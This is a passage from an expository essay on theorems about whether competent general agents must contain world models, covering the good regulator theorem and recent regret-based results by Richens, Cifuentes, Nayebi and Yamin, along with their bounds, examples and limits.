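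Selection in this game affects goals in one way, by working against any goal that requires spending before the end. If one bettor wants a hospital and another wants a yacht, and both save everything until the end, selection favours neither of them, whatever the odds. But if the first gives 3% of their wealth to the hospital after every bet, their fortune shrinks, because Kelly's stake adds only about 2% per bet to their typical wealth.

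## When competence requires a model of the world

A Kelly bettor whose odds keep changing has to track them. Researchers have tried since 1970 to prove more generally that any agent that does well enough at a wide enough range of tasks must have a world model.

### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby put their conclusion in the title of their 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator keeps an outcome steady by responding to disturbances. For example, a regulator in a shower can keep the temperature the same by closing the hot water valve a little when the hot water pressure is high and opening it when the pressure is low. The theorem measures steadiness by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcome becomes less predictable.

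*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Conant and Ashby's theorem proves less than the title of their paper claims. The theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises entropy must have a deterministic policy, so it always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model because it assigns an action to each state of the system. In the shower example, the policy assigns "close" to high pressure and "open" to low pressure.

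However, a deterministic policy can assign the same action to every state. For example, a regulator that always turns the shower off makes the outcome perfectly predictable, so the entropy is zero, but its "model" of the pressure is a constant. It also fails to provide a shower, since low entropy only means that the outcome is steady.

Wentworth repaired the argument in 2021 by requiring the regulator's memory to serve many possible tasks. Suppose you look at the evening sky, write yourself a note, and forget everything else. In the morning, someone offers you a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If you know in advance that the price will be $0.50, the note only has to say whether rain is more likely than not. If the price could be anything from $0 to $1, the note has to give the probability itself. If the note didn't distinguish a 60% chance from a 70% chance, you would make a mistake in one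 of the two cases when the ticket costs $0.65.

### Agents that accept goals

The theorem by Richens and colleagues gives the accuracy an agent's model must have for a given level of competence. Most of the proof works like the rain tickets. The environment has a finite number of states. At each step, the agent sees the current state and takes one of at least two actions. Action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities, with a limit on the error.

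A simple goal specifies states or actions that have to occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A composite goal is a sequence of simple goals, or several such sequences joined by "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs in the right order or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, $n$, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

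An agent here is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Its competence depends on $n$ and on a failure rate, $\delta$. For every composite goal of depth $n$ or less, the agent must satisfy

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{agent}) \;\geq\; (1-\delta) \times \text{the highest achievable } P(\text{success})$$

If the best possible robot would complete a task 80% of the time, a robot with $\delta = 0.25$ must complete it at least 60% of the time. This condition limits regret, the shortfall from the best achievable performance. It doesn't require the agent's preferences to satisfy any axioms.

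### Turning choices into probabilities

Suppose a robot can push a door that opens 70% of the time. A researcher who doesn't know this number gives the robot a goal: either press a red button and then have the door open at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or press a blue button and then have it open more than $k$ times in ten pushes. The first button the robot presses commits it to one half of the goal, so its choice amounts to a bet on how often the door will open.

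| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ openings | Best button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 15% | 85% | blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | red |

As the researcher raises $k$, an optimal robot switches from blue to red at 7, the median number of openings. Dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7. The researcher only needs to know which button the robot would press for each goal, and never has to watch it push the door.

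A less competent robot's choices give a less precise estimate. With $\delta = 0.5$, the robot may press either button when $k$ is 6 or 7, because the worse half of the goal is still more than half as likely to succeed as the better half. The switch could then come at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be from 0.6 to 0.8. More attempts would narrow this range.

The same procedure works for any action in any state, since the agent can always return for another attempt. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

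$$|\hat{P} - P| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each attempt adds two simple goals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result, and the button adds one more. A depth of 101 therefore allows 50 attempts. If $P = 0.5$, an optimal agent gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{100 \times 1}} \approx 0.07$$

and an agent with $\delta = 0.5$ gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{100 \times 0.5}} = 0.10$$

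Even an agent with $\delta = 0.9$ must carry an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. The model's error could be as high as 0.22 at a depth of 101, but no more than about 0.02 at a depth of 10,001. Rare events are an exception. If the door opens once in a thousand pushes, the bound for an optimal agent at a depth of 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so the agent could treat the door as permanently locked.

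Savage's coin tosses measured the cook's beliefs in a similar way. But his axioms only require the cook's bets to be consistent with each other, so the bets reveal the cook's beliefs, true or false. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent's bets succeed nearly as often as possible in the real environment, so the bets reveal how that environment works. Their proof can also recover the agent's own model, if we assume that the agent has one and that its choices are nearly optimal according to that model. This version needs only the agent's top choice for each goal, whereas Savage needs a complete ranking of the options.

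The procedure also requires the researcher to know the agent's goal. Planning finds a policy from a goal and a model, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model, and this procedure infers a model from a policy and a goal. A researcher who knows only the policy still faces Levine's problem that many combinations of goal and model fit the same behaviour.

### Testing the procedure

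Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. The table shows the average error.

| Depth setting used in the questions | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
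| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Giving the agents more experience made the recovered model much more accurate. Raising the depth setting from 50 to 600 made little difference, presumably because most of the remaining error came from what the agents had learned. Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, so $\delta = 1$ and the theorem's bound is useless, but the procedure still worked well on average.

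The agents already had explicit world models, which they used to plan. When an agent had to choose between two halves of a goal, it used its model to calculate which was more likely to succeed. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from choices alone, even when the agent is far from perfect, but it doesn't test whether an agent without a built-in model would develop one.

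### Short-sighted agents

An agent that only pursues immediate results doesn't need a world model. Suppose a robot must choose the button that is more likely to open a door at the next step. It needs to know which button is better, but not whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%.

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result for goals that the agent must achieve immediately after its first action. Even if an agent is optimal for all such goals, its policy implies no bound on any single transition probability. The proof considers an environment in which every action has the same effect. Every choice is then optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so the agent's choices can't rule out any value.

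Nayebi connects this to the weakness of the good regulator theorem. A constant policy may be enough for immediate control, but it fails when success depends on coordinating several steps.

### Randomness and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent is deterministic and sees the whole state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

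An agent that acts at random can hide what it knows. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between the red and blue buttons and then does everything else perfectly. It succeeds at least half as often as the best robot on each either-or goal, but its choice of button tells us nothing about the door. The theorem for random policies therefore requires $\delta$ to be below 1/2. With $m$ attempts, its error bound is

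$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and 50 attempts, this is about 0.11 at $\delta = 0$ and 0.14 at $\delta = 0.25$. The original bounds for a deterministic agent are 0.07 and 0.08.

The extension to hidden states seems implausibly strong, since it applies even to a robot that sees exactly the same thing in every state and so never knows where it is. It holds for this robot because the goals have no deadline. If the robot wanders at random, it will eventually reach the door and push it as many times as it needs to. Its only important decision is which button to press at the start, and for that it has to know how often the door opens.

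Cifuentes points out that the goals still refer to the true states, so the robot can achieve a goal without realising it. If the goals referred only to what the robot sees, a robot that always sees the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the door. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false, since wandering at random would no longer be optimal. The result therefore shows less about agents with limited senses than its generality suggests.

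Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. A goal about at most or more than $k$ openings in 50 attempts covers every possible sequence of results, and there are $2^{50}$ of these, or about a thousand trillion. The simpler goals have only two sequences. For example, an optimal robot might have to choose between the door opening on the next push and the door staying shut for the next $s$ pushes. If it bets on the door staying shut when $s = 3$ but on the door opening when $s = 4$, then

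$$(1-P)^4 \;\leq\; P \;\leq\; (1-P)^3$$

which puts $P$ between about 0.28 and 0.32. Longer runs give better estimates, with an error that shrinks roughly as $(\log n)/n$.

### Competence on average

If an agent always fails even one goal, its worst-case failure rate is 1. Nayebi's theorem instead assumes a limit on the agent's *average* regret, $\bar{\delta}$, over the either-or goals for all states, actions, results and values of $k$. It also allows random policies.

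The proof separates close bets from clear ones. A bet is clear if the better side has a probability of at least $1/2 + \gamma$, where we can choose $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.25$, a bet at 75% against 25% just counts as clear. A robot that chooses the wrong side of this bet 3% of the time succeeds 73.5% of the time instead of 75%, so its regret is 0.02. Low average regret therefore limits how often the agent can be wrong about clear bets. It says little about close bets, but with many attempts only a small share of the values of $k$ give close ones. With $m$ attempts, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

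$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}} \;+\; \bar{\delta}\,\frac{1+2\gamma}{4\gamma}$$

plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. For $\gamma = 0.25$, 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 0.01, the two terms are about 0.017 and 0.015, so the bound is about 0.03.

More attempts reduce the first term but not the second, because an agent with an average regret of 0.01 could be perfect at 99% of the goals and fail completely at the rest. Such an agent might know nothing about one small part of its environment.

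Nayebi proves that an agent's competence at these goals can reveal what an action is likely to do, but generally not what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. Suppose a drug and a placebo each cure half of the patients who take them. Perhaps half of the patients would recover whichever they took, and the others would stay ill. Or perhaps half would recover only with the drug and the other half only with the placebo. A patient who recovered after taking the drug would also have recovered on the placebo in the first case, but would have stayed ill in the second. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so even an optimal agent need not know which one is true.

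Richens and colleagues also describe how an agent may be able to achieve all its goals without knowing what causes what. For example, if two gauges on a machine always move together, the agent may not need to know which one drives the other unless someone disconnects one of them. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model, so adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

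### What an agent has to remember

If an agent can't see the whole state, it may also need to remember what it has seen. Suppose the robot faces a closed door that opens 75% of the time if the caretaker has just left and 25% of the time if the caretaker left hours ago. The door looks the same in both cases, so the robot has to treat them alike if its memory doesn't distinguish them. If it always bets that the door will open, its regret is 0 in the first case and 2/3 in the second, for an average of 1/3. No other way of betting gives a lower average.

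Nayebi turns this into a general theorem. If 30% of the test cases involve pairs of histories like these that the agent's memory confuses, its average regret must be at least 0.1. An agent with lower regret must distinguish more of the histories. This extends Wentworth's repair to agents that are good but not optimal, and it likewise holds only if the tasks require the distinction. If two agents do nearly perfectly on the same tests and remember only the distinctions they need, their memories must be the same except for the labels.

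Some of these distinctions last a long time, such as whether the agent is in a dangerous period or a safe one. Nayebi compares the memory variables that track them to basic functions of emotion, without claiming that the agents feel anything. The theorem shows only that the agent's memory must differ between dangerous and safe periods when they call for opposite bets.

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider agents that know their goal but not which version of the environment they are in. They prove that if two versions require different actions in the same state, and an agent does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory on reaching that state must differ between the versions. For example, suppose every good policy is certain to reach a fork in the road, and a wrong turn there would lower an agent's expected score by 0.2. The theorem then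 applies to any agent that scores within 0.1 of the best possible in both versions.

The experiment uses a corridor that leads to a fork, with one exit above it and one below. In half of the episodes, the controls for "up" and "down" are swapped. The agent knows which exit to reach but not whether the controls are swapped.

| Agent | Success rate | Accuracy when guessing the controls from its memory on later visits to the fork | Error when predicting the next position from its memory | Error without using its memory |
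| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 28% | 28% |
| Short window of recent steps | 88% | 97% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent network, sees positions | 75% | 97% | 17% | 46% |
| Recurrent network, sees positions and its own actions | 78% | 100% | 28% | 48% |

The middle column shows the theorem's main prediction most clearly. After an agent with memory had tried an exit and returned to the fork, its internal activity showed almost perfectly whether the controls were swapped. The success rates are harder to interpret. An agent without memory could succeed half the time by picking a direction, so its 19% reflects trouble in training as well as missing information. A recurrent network told about the controls succeeded only 78% of the time, so the other recurrent networks may also have fallen short for reasons unrelated to memory.

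When an agent first reaches the fork, its memory can't contain any information about whether the controls are swapped, because the corridor gives no evidence about them. No agent could meet the theorem's standard of competence on that visit, because that standard compares the agent with the best policy for each version of the controls. A real agent needs a few steps to find out which version it faces.

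An agent can remember which version of its environment it is in without having a world model. To derive a world model, Yamin and colleagues also assume that the agent's memory contains enough information to estimate the agent's chances of achieving a set of extra goals, each of which tests what will happen at the next step. They prove that someone could reconstruct the probabilities of the next step from that memory. This conclusion is close to the assumption, so the theorem about telling environments apart is more surprising.

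### Hypothetical goals instead of hypothetical lotteries

These theorems assume competence instead of preference axioms, which Richens and colleagues consider easier to defend because we can measure it. We can indeed watch a robot succeed or fail without asking what it would choose given different options. But regret compares the robot with the best possible policy, and finding that policy generally requires knowing how the environment works. A researcher who could check the theorem's assumption exactly would already have the world model. Comparing the robot with the best robot built so far is more practical, but it may underestimate the regret.

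The goals also come from outside the agent. This is natural for a robot or a language model that follows instructions, but much less so for E. coli, which cannot be given a goal such as tumbling at most six times in the next ten seconds. Wentworth wanted to derive both the bacterium's goal and its world model, but the theorems about goal-following agents address only the world model and treat the goal as an input.

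These theorems also require answers to many hypothetical questions. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and result. With 50 attempts for each, the original procedure needs answers about roughly 100,000 goals, although a more efficient search would reduce the number. Nobody would ever give the agent most of these goals. In one of the theorems for hidden states, Nayebi recovers probabilities by having the agent choose between betting on an event and taking a lottery with a known chance of winning, for many different chances. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's ticket holder faced a similar choice between a boat and a lottery.

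Hypothetical goals are still easier to make sense of than Karl's choice between dancing and singing, because an agent that follows instructions can receive a new goal without revising its whole picture of the world. But a goal, like an offer, can be evidence. If someone asks a robot to open a door on more than 45 of 50 pushes, the robot might reasonably conclude that the door is loose. The theorems avoid this problem by comparing the agent with the best policy for an environment that stays the same whatever the goal. An agent that had learned to treat instructions as clues could do badly on these artificial goals even if it was very good at its normal work.

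An agent's normal work may not require the competence that the theorems assume. A delivery robot could reach every address on time without knowing which half of an either-or goal about doors to choose. Nayebi accepts that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

### A model in the policy

If an agent has the required competence, the theorems establish that its policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses this model to plan or knows what it contains.

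The robot at the door could follow a printed table that lists a button for each value of $k$. The table contains a model of the door in the sense that we could work out from it that the door opens about 70% of the time. But the number 0.7 appears nowhere in the table, and the robot never calculates with it.

In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need explicit representations, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. They are right that an agent must learn the *information* in a world model to succeed at enough long tasks. But Brooks's claim was about explicit representations, and the printed table contains none.

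An agent is more likely to have a separate model if its memory is limited. In the environment with 20 states, a table of answers to the 100,000 questions would be much larger than a list of 2,000 probabilities and a rule for using them, so such an agent would have a reason to store the list. None of the theorems includes limited memory in its conditions for a world model, so it would have to be an additional premise.

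### Where does the competence come from?

Nayebi's results, which he calls selection theorems, identify properties that an agent must have if its regret is low. They don't describe a selection process, so they apply equally whether the agent evolved or an engineer wrote its policy by hand.

To use these theorems as predictions, we need a reason to expect agents to have low regret on the right goals. Richens and colleagues suggest one for animals. If an animal has to solve simple navigation tasks without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure would kill it, it needs the kind of competence that requires a world model. But danger alone doesn't produce that competence, because selection also needs variation and retention, and the lineage must not evolve an easier way to survive, such as staying away from the dangerous place.

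A developer can train an AI system by rewarding it for succeeding at thousands of tasks, then measure its average regret on them. If the tasks were varied enough and the regret was low, the developer could use the theorems to infer what the system must have learned. The theorems don't establish how much training that would take, or whether the system would do equally well on goals that were not part of its training.
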